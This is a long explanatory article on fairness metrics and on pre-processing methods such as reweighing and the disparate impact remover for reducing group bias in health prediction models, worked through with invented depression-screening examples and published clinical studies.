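# Reweighing, disparate impact removal and other pre-processing methods for reducing bias in health prediction models

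## Missed cases, protected groups and the measures of a gap

Health prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Researchers fit a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A clinic then applies it to new patients and follows up those with a high estimated risk. A model that does well on average can still work better for some groups than for others. For example, it may identify most of the depressed women in a practice but miss a sizable share of the depressed men.

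In this example, sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic used to define the groups whose model errors are compared. Ethnicity, age and income band are other common choices. Pre-processing methods try to narrow gaps between groups by changing the data before training. Reweighing changes how much each past patient counts. The disparate impact remover changes the values of the features, the recorded items the model takes as inputs, such as age or blood pressure. Whether either method has helped depends on how the gap is measured, and the common measures can give conflicting results.

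### The measures, worked through

In an invented example, a model screens 1,000 women and 1,000 men for depression. 200 of the women and 100 of the men have depression, so the prevalence (the share of a group recorded as having the condition) is 20% among women and 10% among men. This ratio is realistic. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which women are about twice as likely as men to develop depression during their lifetime.

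| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, flagged (true positives) | 150 | 60 |
| Depression, not flagged (false negatives) | 50 | 40 |
| No depression, flagged (false positives) | 160 | 90 |
| No depression, not flagged (true negatives) | 640 | 810 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it is 75% for women (150 of 200) and 60% for men (60 of 100). The false negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses, which is 25% for women and 40% for men. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, which is 20% for women (160 of 800) and 10% for men (90 of 900). Specificity is one minus the FPR.

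The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the difference in TPR between groups. Subtracting the women's TPR from the men's gives 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, which means the model finds a smaller share of the men's cases. An EOD of 0 would mean the two rates are equal. The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which defined equal opportunity as equal TPR across groups, and equalized odds as the stricter condition that both TPR and FPR be equal. The paper's examples were loans, college places and promotions, where a positive prediction benefits the person directly. In health, the positive label is an illness, and the benefit is the care a patient receives after being flagged.

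Studies differ in the sign they give the EOD. Dang and colleagues subtract the highest group TPR from the lowest, so their EOD is never above zero and, with several income bands, compares only the bands with the highest and lowest TPR. Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, put an absolute value in the formula but report signed gaps, each against the largest group. Both teams accept an EOD between −0.1 and 0.1, and the invented model falls outside that range. The range is a convention, and it is less reliable for small groups. The widest gap in the pneumonia study was −0.26, for patients aged 29 or younger under one of the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.09.

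The average odds difference (AOD) is the mean of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. Here it is (−0.15 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.125. Gaps in opposite directions cancel each other, so Drukker and colleagues average their absolute values instead. Even that average can mask a difference in one of the two rates. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia detector and a test set with 250 cases and 250 non-cases of each sex. The detector found 205 of the men's cases and 200 of the women's, and raised 55 false alarms among the men and 73 among the women. The TPR gap, men minus women, is 0.02 and the FPR gap is about −0.07. Their mean is about −0.03, and the mean of their absolute values is about 0.05. Both figures pass the 0.1 test, although women had about a third more false alarms than men.

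Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, regardless of who is ill. The invented model flags 310 women (31%) and 150 men (15%), so the statistical parity difference is 0.15 − 0.31, or −0.16, and the disparate impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.31, or 0.48. Feldman and colleagues, who devised the disparate impact remover, linked this ratio to the "80% rule" in the legal literature, under which a ratio of 0.8 or less signals disparate impact.

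A fairness measure needs a measure of overall performance alongside it, since a model that flags nobody has an EOD of 0. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor choice here because the invented model gets 1,660 of 2,000 patients right (83%), while a model that flags nobody would get 1,700 right (85%). Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, suits conditions that few patients have. With the sexes pooled, the invented model's sensitivity is 210 of 300 (70%) and its specificity is 1,450 of 1,700 (85%), so its balanced accuracy is about 0.78, compared with 0.5 for the model that flags nobody.

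The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Computing it does not require choosing a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (210 of 460 here, or 46%), and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them have the condition. A model that is calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated within a group.

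### Why many health studies compare true positive rates

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered 467 studies. Of the 435 that used measures of fairness between groups, 346 compared some aspect of performance, such as TPR, and 134 compared rates of positive predictions. Only 14 looked at calibration.

TPR is preferred because a missed case can do more harm than a false alarm. Dang and colleagues were working towards a depression screening tool for primary care. A patient with a false alarm would still see a clinician, who could draw on further symptoms and correct the mistake, while a patient the model missed might get no treatment. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* gives the same reason for comparing missed findings in screening and triage tools. *Refocusing algorithmic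 fairness on feature-level bias*, a study of hospitalisation prediction, uses the false negative rate to measure undertreatment in minority groups.

This reasoning holds only if the step after a flag is cheap and harmless. UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, is a borderline case. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, when the risk is 2% or more. At that threshold specificity is about 35%, so roughly two in three children without an infection get the recommendation. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared an early version that used race as a feature with a later one that dropped race and added two other features. The TPR gap between Black and other children was significantly narrower in the later version. Among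 the Black children whose recommendations they traced, the later version newly recommended catheterisation for 27 and stopped recommending it for 7; among the other children, the figures were 8 and 35. But the expected utility of the decisions, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, barely changed. The change in the utility gap between the groups was not statistically significant, so the study did not show that narrowing the TPR gap made the children's outcomes more equal. The team valued outcomes by what an insurer or patient might pay, and other values could give a different result.

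False alarms matter more in the cases that Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call polar, where one end of the risk scale is plainly better for the patient. If a high score gets a patient a donor organ or a place in intensive care, each wrongly flagged patient takes it from someone else. If a high score can lead to involuntary commitment or a child abuse investigation, the person wrongly flagged is harmed directly. Equal TPR alone is a poor goal in such settings, and equalized odds or a separate check of the FPR is more suitable. Dang and colleagues similarly distinguish primary from secondary care, and want the two error rates balanced in secondary care. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes the choice of measure as a matter of policy, and these cases support that view, since the right measure differs among them even though the arithmetic is the same.

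### One threshold and unequal prevalence

Most classifiers predict a patient's risk, then compare it with a threshold to decide whether to flag the patient. A single threshold for everyone usually finds a smaller share of cases in the group with lower recorded prevalence, even though it seems even-handed. A second invented example shows why. The prevalence is again 20% in women and 10% in men, and the model sorts patients into three levels of risk.

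| Predicted risk | Women (of whom cases) | Men (of whom cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 (20) | 750 (30) |
| 20% | 300 (60) | 200 (40) |
| 60% | 200 (120) | 50 (30) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. With a threshold of 50%, it flags only the people in the bottom row, finding 120 of the 200 cases in women (60%) but 30 of the 100 in men (30%). Fewer men reach the high-risk level, and most men with depression have records that suggest little risk. The FPR is also lower in men, at about 2% compared with 10% in women.

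Paulus and Kent state that, at any single threshold, a well-calibrated model never has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups whose outcome rates differ, apart from the unrealistic case of perfect prediction. Forcing the error rates to match makes a flagged patient's probability of having the condition differ between the groups. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups, half of the flagged patients have the condition where prevalence is 20%, and about 63% do where it is 30%.

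The depression data fit this account. Dang and colleagues fitted logistic regression models to four datasets. In the three where women had the higher recorded rate of depression, the models identified a significantly larger share of women's cases than men's. The gap reached 0.41 in the smallest of these, a study of 911 young Americans. In the fourth dataset, of students in Nice, depression was about equally common in both sexes and the TPR gap was not significant. The team also found that the model assigned men lower probabilities in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Lower probabilities would give men a lower TPR at a threshold of 0.5, as the team writes. The team also writes that men would have a higher FPR, but lower scores among healthy men would reduce false alarms.

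Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe an exception in which the model does not take the protected attribute as an input and the disease looks alike in both groups: ill men have the same spread of feature values as ill women, and healthy men the same as healthy women. TPR and FPR are then equal whatever the prevalence, but the model is miscalibrated because it overstates risk in the group where the disease is rarer. Giving the model the protected attribute corrects the calibration and generally brings the gap back.

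Prevalence does not explain every gap. Drukker and colleagues tested nine models that graded COVID-19 lung disease from chest X-rays, in a population where older patients tended to have more severe disease. Seven of the nine had a markedly lower TPR for the youngest patients, as expected given the lower prevalence of severe disease among them. Five also had a lower TPR for patients aged 85 and over, which low prevalence is unlikely to explain.

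Unequal error rates may come from discrimination or from different distributions of risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the rates alone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem infra-marginality. A TPR gap is therefore a reason to look for a cause. Recorded prevalence can also be wrong, for example if doctors have overlooked the condition in one group.

### Demographic parity is a different goal

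The share of a group that a model flags equals prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the gap between their flag rates equals the difference in prevalence × (TPR − FPR). Their flag rates are therefore equal only if prevalence is equal or the model flags healthy patients as often as ill ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove the corresponding result for average risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

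A perfect model would flag exactly the 200 women and 100 men with depression. Its EOD would be 0, but it would violate demographic parity, with a ratio of 0.5. Achieving parity would require flagging 100 healthy men or missing 100 depressed women. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and add that it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in another as long as the same percentage of each group is selected.

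Two groups can have equal TPRs and still meet demographic parity if their FPRs are allowed to differ. If the men's TPR in the first table rose to 75%, the same as the women's, their FPR would have to be 26% for their flag rate to match the women's 31%. The women's FPR is 20%, so a larger share of healthy men than healthy women would get false alarms. This matters for pre-processing because reweighing and the disparate impact remover both grew out of work on demographic parity, while health studies mostly judge them by TPR.

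### Three stages of mitigation and seven classifiers

Bias mitigation can take place at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, for example by adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the quantity that the algorithm minimises. Post-processing leaves the fitted model alone and adjusts its outputs, often through a separate threshold for each group. Of the 267 studies in the review by Liu and colleagues that tried to reduce bias, 176 used in-processing, 96 pre-processing and 31 post-processing, with some using more than one. In-processing ties the remedy to a particular kind of model. Pre-processing is finished before the fitting starts, so researchers can combine it with many kinds of classifier, the general name for a model that sorts patients into classes. Seven are common:

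- Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates patients with and without the condition by the widest margin.
- A decision tree splits patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features and predicts from the mix of outcomes in the final group.
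- A random forest fits many decision trees to random samples of the data and averages their predictions.
- Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but fits them one after another, each to the errors that remain; XGBoost is a widely used version.
- Nearest neighbours predicts a patient's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar patients in the training data.
- A neural network passes the features through layers of simple weighted calculations, whose weights the training adjusts step by step to reduce error.

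## Measuring the gap and finding its cause before changing the data

Whichever classifier a team uses, it should measure the gap in an ordinary model and look for the cause before changing any training data. Without that baseline, the team can't tell whether a method for reducing bias worked. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, reviewed 12 studies, two of which tested such methods without an untreated model for comparison. A team that doesn't know the cause of the gap may also change accurate data and leave the errors in place.

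### The baseline audit

The audit starts with how the model will be used in care. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) separates tools that inform a decision between doctor and patient, such as whether to refer for a prostate biopsy, from tools that ration a scarce resource, such as transplants. In the biopsy case, the main worry is that the model is less accurate for some groups, whereas even an accurate model can distribute transplants unfairly. The use also determines the threshold, which may be a level of risk (2% for UTICalc) or a share of patients set by capacity, such as the top 3%. The team should set the threshold before looking at results by group, because changing it changes every group's TPR and FPR.

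The next step is to tabulate the number of patients, the number of cases and the prevalence in each group, separately for the training and test data. A sample that is large enough overall may contain very few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a model for acute kidney injury for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 participants. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian, and only some of the patients in each group would be cases.

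The table should include patients whose group is "other" or unknown. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study of readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. Only the "Other" race category failed the study's disparate impact test. That category made up less than 6% of the patients and may have included people whose race the hospital had recorded incorrectly.

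The team then trains a model on the untreated data, using the same features, classifier and settings it will later use on the treated data, and tests it on held-out patients. The team reports TPR and FPR with intervals for each group. Flag rates, precision and most other measures can be calculated from these two rates and the prevalence, so reporting many of them adds little. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, found that 26 fairness measures from common toolkits fell into seven clusters. Calibration within each group is worth adding because it cannot be calculated from TPR and FPR.

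### How far chance can move a TPR

The precision of a group's TPR depends on the number of cases in the group, regardless of how many healthy patients it includes. The standard error is √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n), where n is the number of cases. If a group has 20 cases and the model finds 14, the TPR is 0.70 and the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 20), or about 0.10. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.50 to 0.90. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 0.48 to 0.85. Finding one more case would raise the TPR by 0.05.

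The gap between two groups' rates is less certain than either rate. Suppose the comparison group has 100 cases and a TPR of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04. The gap is −0.10 and its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.04²), or about 0.11. The resulting interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.12, so the smaller group's TPR could be much lower than the comparison group's or slightly higher.

Small test sets can also produce gaps by chance. If two groups have 20 cases each and the model's true TPR is 0.70 in both, the measured gap will fall outside the conventional range of −0.1 to 0.1 nearly 40% of the time. A team could try to correct such a gap and see it disappear in the next sample even if the correction had no effect. At TPRs near 0.70, estimating the gap to within 0.1 either way takes about 160 cases per group. At 10% prevalence, the test set alone would need about 1,600 patients per group.

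Published test sets are often too small to measure a gap between groups precisely. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes at least 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, or about 2,800 patients at 10% prevalence. One of the studies it covers had 139 cases in total. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives, but even 30 positives leave a standard error of 0.08 at a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.70. Its comparison of diabetes TPRs by race uses 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 readmissions from 24 patients in the other. Repeat admissions of the same person are not independent, so the confidence interval should treat the patient as the unit.

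Many teams compute intervals with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recompute the gap. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). For example, if a group has eight cases and the model finds all of them, every redrawn set that contains a case from that group gives a TPR of 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval would run from 68% to 100%.

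An unclear result is not evidence of equality. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit tool for clinical risk models, notes that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the test may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) lists four responses to a measured gap: mitigate it, monitor it, collect more data or take no action. When the interval around the measured gap includes both zero and a gap large enough to harm patients, collecting more data, perhaps from further years or other clinics, will usually help more than reweighing.

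### Five causes of a gap

If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the right change to the data depends on its cause. Several causes can be present at once.

| Cause | Check | Change it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in prevalence | Calibration within each group, using labels the team has verified | None as a correction; reweighing only as a deliberate trade-off |
| Under-recorded cases | Questionnaires or chart review in a sample from each group | Corrected labels |
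| Label that stands for something else | Direct measures of health, compared between groups at the same predicted risk | A different label |
| Too few patients in a group | Whether the group's TPR rises as training includes more of its patients | More patients from that group |
| Features measured or distributed differently | A reference test, compared with the recorded value in each group | Corrected measurements; edited values if correction is impossible |

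Where the difference in prevalence is real, the labels are correct. Reweighing would make group and label independent in the training data, so the model would be trained as if the difference did not exist. A team may still want to do this to make sensitivity more equal across groups. Huang and colleagues describe a screening tool with poor sensitivity in a low-risk group, and say that making it fairer would mean bringing the sensitivities closer together. But reweighing for this purpose is a decision about who gets follow-up, and it can make the predicted risks less accurate. Using a separate threshold for each group could serve the same aim without changing the data.

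Low recorded prevalence can also mean that doctors overlooked cases. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses may reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of standard criteria. In a postpartum depression study that Huang and colleagues reviewed, Black women were in worse health than White women with the same predicted risk. Under-recording is hard to detect because the overlooked cases are usually missing from the test data too, which distorts the TPR.

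Suppose 100 men in a test set have depression but doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them. The model flags 45 of the diagnosed men and 10 of the undiagnosed. The measured TPR is 45 out of 60, or 75%, while the true TPR is 55 out of 100, or 55%. If the women's records are complete and their TPR is 75%, the measured EOD is 0 but the true value is −0.20. The audit also counts the model's 10 correct flags of undiagnosed men as false alarms.

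Wrong diagnoses lower the measured TPR instead. Suppose 200 women have depression and the model flags 150 of them. Doctors have also recorded depression in 50 women who do not have it, and the model flags 10 of these. The measured TPR drops from 75% to 64% (160 of 250), although the model still finds the same 150 true cases.

When some cases go undiagnosed, the measured TPR is right on average only if the model is equally likely to flag diagnosed and undiagnosed cases. That is unlikely when the patients doctors overlook also have sparse records. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* lists the need for accurate positive labels among the measure's limitations. An independent check should therefore include patients with no diagnosis. Reweighing cannot find the missed cases, although it can give the recorded ones more influence.

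### Health spending as a label for health need

The best-known example of a misleading label is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs for the coming year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra care.

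Obermeyer and colleagues found that the score predicted cost well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, which the team attributed to unequal access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need. The team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

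An audit that used high cost as the condition could easily have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

The team then trained three new models that differed only in their label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the Black share was 14.1% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The top 3% under the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while the top 3% under the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions.

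The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label combining predicted health and predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that changing the label was enough and no new fitting technique was needed. This is strong evidence for checking the label before considering reweighing. A model trained with weights that balance high spending between groups would still learn to predict spending.

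When a team has only a proxy label, adding features can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They recommend leaving out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction.

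They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, with two models that both predicted cost. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

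Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest checking a label by collecting the true outcome for a subset of people rather than everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for choosing between the same three candidate labels, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

### Small groups and uneven measurements

When a group has few patients in the training data, the model relies mostly on patterns from larger groups. Reweighing can make 40 patients count as much as 400, but it adds no information, and the model may overfit to those 40. Adding more patients from the group is a better remedy. Horsfall and colleagues give the example of the pooled cohort equations, a US calculator for heart disease risk, whose 2018 revision used a more diverse dataset and predicted risk significantly better, especially for Black Americans.

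Features can also mean different things in different groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues describe a deliberate adjustment in a common estimate of kidney function, which raised Black patients' values by about 16% and delayed their diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. A team with the original blood results can recalculate the estimate without the adjustment.

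Even a justified correction can have side effects. Horsfall and colleagues cite a study of hypothetical cases in which switching to race-neutral lung function values cut surgeons' referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

The disparate impact remover may be suitable when group differences in a feature come from how it was measured and no better measurement is available, but it is a poor choice when the differences reflect health. In the health-spending study, Black patients' average HbA1c, a blood marker of diabetes, was 6.4%, compared with 5.9% for White patients. Moving both groups to a common distribution would remove some of the information about that illness from the model's inputs.

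### Favourable labels and privileged groups

Coding errors can make an audit show a gap in the wrong direction even when the data are sound. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced an open-source toolkit, AIF360, whose users must name a "favourable" label and a "privileged" group. A favourable label is an outcome that benefits the person, such as getting a loan or not being arrested. A privileged group is one that has historically had a systematic advantage. AIF360 counts a true positive when the true and predicted labels are both favourable, and subtracts the privileged group's true positive rate from the unprivileged group's.

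Illness is bad but a diagnosis may bring care, and researchers have coded a positive disease prediction as both favourable and unfavourable. *Architectural Design of a Blockchain-Enabled, Federated Learning Platform for Algorithmic Fairness* treats it as favourable because it allows early treatment. Majumder and colleagues treat the absence of disease as favourable in a heart dataset. *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction* (2022) counts anxiety as the positive outcome in its disparate impact ratio, but calls the absence of anxiety more desirable when explaining its choice of error rate.

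It is just as unclear which group is privileged. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* defines the privileged group as the one with the lower risk of adverse outcomes, and lists men as privileged. But men are disadvantaged by a depression model that misses depression in more men than women.

The first invented depression model above found 75% of women's cases and 60% of men's. For a screening tool like this, the correct coding makes depression the favourable label and men the unprivileged group.

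| Coding | EOD | AOD | Statistical parity difference | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.15 | −0.125 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| Groups swapped | +0.15 | +0.125 | +0.16 | 2.07 |
| Labels swapped | +0.10 | +0.125 | +0.16 | 1.23 |
| Both swapped | −0.10 | −0.125 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

Either mistake alone reverses the sign of every difference and moves the ratio to the other side of 1, so the model appears to favour men. Swapping the labels also turns the toolkit's "true positive rate" into specificity, so the EOD compares healthy men with healthy women and leaves out missed cases. Making both mistakes restores the signs and is harder to notice. The EOD is then at the edge of the accepted range and the ratio passes the 80% rule, although the model still misses 40% of depressed men.

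Defaults add to the risk. In one AIF360 function, 1 marks the privileged group by default, while in PyHealth, a toolkit for health data, it marks the protected group. Huang and colleagues also found that some studies define the EOD by TPR and others by the false negative rate, which gives the opposite sign. A simple safeguard is to print the numbers of found and missed cases in each group, calculate the TPR gap by hand and compare it with the toolkit's figure.

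## How reweighing changes the weight of each patient

Reweighing gives each patient in the training data a weight that depends only on the patient's group and label. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) described the method, along with relabelling and resampling, for problems such as hiring, where past decisions may have favoured one group. They wanted an accurate classifier whose predictions did not correlate with the protected attribute, and they measured discrimination by the statistical parity difference.

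In one of their motivating examples, several researchers survey patients in different hospitals, and one researcher records anxiety more readily than the others. The recorded rates then differ between hospitals even if the patients do not. Removing that difference from the data makes sense if it came from the labelling. A team that reweighs depression records by sex is also assuming that the difference in recorded rates came from labelling, unless it is knowingly giving up some accuracy for more equal sensitivity.

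### Computing the weights

The formula is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each patient's weight is the share of patients who would have that patient's group and label if group and label were independent, divided by the share who actually have them. A weight above 1 means that the combination is rarer than it would be if the two were independent.

An invented training set has 600 women, 120 of them with depression, and 400 men, 40 of them with depression. The prevalence is 20% in women, 10% in men and 16% overall. Each man with depression gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 1.60.

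| | Patients | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with depression | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |
| Women without depression | 480 | 504 | 1.05 |
| Men with depression | 40 | 64 | 1.60 |
| Men without depression | 360 | 336 | 0.93 |

Multiplying each count by its weight gives the expected number. The weighted prevalence is therefore 96 / 600 in women and 64 / 400 in men, or 16% in both.

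In practice the method has four steps:

1. Set the test patients aside, then count the four cells in the training set only. In cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, count them afresh in each round.
2. Compute the four weights and give each training patient the weight of their cell.
3. Pass the weights to the learner along with the original features and labels. Most learners multiply each patient's contribution to the training error by the weight, so an error on a depressed man costs twice as much as the same error on a depressed woman. Some learners ignore weights.
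4. Test the model on unweighted patients.

Kamiran and Calders followed the same rule in their experiments, changing the training folds but not the test folds. An example notebook for the AIF360 toolkit, *demo lime.ipynb*, computes the weights on the training set and passes them to a logistic regression as sample weights. If the patients already have weights, for instance from a national health survey, AIF360 sums those weights instead of counting patients, then multiplies each patient's existing weight by the new one.

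A team that weights the test set by mistake may not notice. All patients in the same group with the same outcome have the same weight, so each group's TPR and FPR don't change. Flag rates, precision and accuracy change because the weights alter each group's prevalence. If the outcome is more common in women, a model with the same TPR and FPR for both sexes would appear to flag equal shares of women and men, although it flags a larger share of women among real patients.

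### What changes in the data

Reweighing changes no feature value or label, and AIF360 returns the samples exactly as it received them. The weights do change the joint distribution of group and label, which is what the learner fits. Depressed men go from 4% of the total weight to 6.4%, and depressed women from 12% to 9.6%, while women still make up 60% of the total and patients with depression 16%. Descriptions of the method are often imprecise about what changes. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes reweighing as "leaving the data itself unchanged", then adds that it subtly changes the composition of the data. The two statements are compatible if "the data itself" means the individual records.

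Reweighing also changes the distribution of features within each sex, without altering any patient's record. Suppose that in both sexes, 50% of patients with depression and 10% of patients without depression have a record of poor sleep. Before weighting, 18% of women and 14% of men have such a record. After weighting, the figure is 16.4% for both.

Within a single cell, everything stays the same. If depressed men tend to have sparser records than depressed women, they still do after reweighing.

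### Small cells and several attributes

Weights become unreliable when a cell has few patients. Suppose a large training set with an overall prevalence of 16% includes a group of 40 people. If illness were independent of group, we would expect 6.4 cases in that group. If only two are recorded, each case gets a weight of 3.2. One more recorded case would lower the weight to about 2.1, and one fewer would raise it to 6.4. The total weight of the group's cases is the same each time, so if there is only one case, that patient's record represents all the illness in the group. If there are no recorded cases, the formula divides by zero, and the group has no case to give more weight to.

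One option is to cap the weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests this for a related problem, in which weights make the training data resemble a different target population. The cap limits the influence of any one patient but leaves some of the imbalance. With a cap of 2, the two cases in the group of 40 would count as four, and the group's weighted prevalence would be about 11% instead of 16%. Merging small groups also makes the weights more stable, but it hides differences between the merged groups.

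The formula works for any number of groups because it makes the weighted prevalence in each group equal to the overall prevalence. Kamiran and Calders tested it on one attribute with two values, and suggested merging the values into two sets when an attribute has more. They recognised that handling several attributes at once would be harder. For example, Black women may be at a disadvantage in data where White women are favoured, and comparing all women with all men would not show this.

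The usual solution is to treat each combination of attributes as a group, as the newer AIF360 interface does when a user names more than one attribute. If every combination has the same weighted prevalence, so do the groups defined by each attribute alone, but the reverse is not true. Suppose that 300 of the 600 women in the example are under 40 and account for 90 of the 120 cases. Weighting by sex alone brings the women's overall prevalence to 16%, but leaves it at about 25% among the younger women and 8% among the older ones.

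Combining attributes quickly reduces the number of patients in each cell. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 groups, or 48 cells when each group is split by outcome. In a training set of 1,000 patients with 160 cases, that leaves fewer than seven cases per group on average. Numerical attributes such as age and income must also be divided into bands first, and the choice of bands affects the weights. Kamiran and Calders left numerical attributes as an open problem.

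Reweighing by one attribute can also increase bias by another. In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, weights based on neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias by deprivation but increased bias by race. Weights based on language created a gap where there had been none, raising the ratio of TPRs between patients who did not speak English and those who did from 0.91 to 1.35. A team that reweighs by one attribute should therefore repeat the baseline audit for every attribute.

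### The shift in log-odds

For logistic regression, we can work out how the weights change predicted risks. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above.

Consider all the patients in one group who share the same feature values. Their odds of depression are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases. Reweighing multiplies the cases by one weight, w₁, and the non-cases by another, w₀, so it multiplies the odds by w₁ / w₀. The weight formula simplifies to P(label) / P(label given group), which gives

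shift in log-odds = ln(w₁ / w₀) = logit(overall prevalence) − logit(group prevalence)

In the example, logit(0.16) is −1.66, logit(0.20) is −1.39 and logit(0.10) is −2.20. The log-odds therefore shift by −0.27 for every woman and +0.54 for every man, whatever their other features. A logistic regression that includes sex can represent this change by adjusting only the intercept and the coefficient for sex. If women are the reference group, the intercept falls by 0.27 and the coefficient for being male rises by 0.81.

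Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the same expression and state that it holds in large samples for a correctly specified, unpenalised logistic regression that includes group membership. Correctly specified means that the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the model's features. If they are not, the weights also affect which patients the model fits well, and the other coefficients can change. A penalty on large coefficients, which many software packages apply by default, can prevent part of the shift.

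The requirement to include group membership matters most in practice, because many teams remove the protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders preferred classifiers that do not use it at prediction time. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a postpartum depression model, removed race before fitting a logistic regression with Kamiran and Calders's weights. A model without the attribute has no single coefficient that can absorb the shift, so it can respond only through proxies, the features that carry information about group membership. It may then lower, instead of raise, the predicted risk for a man whose record looks like a typical woman's.

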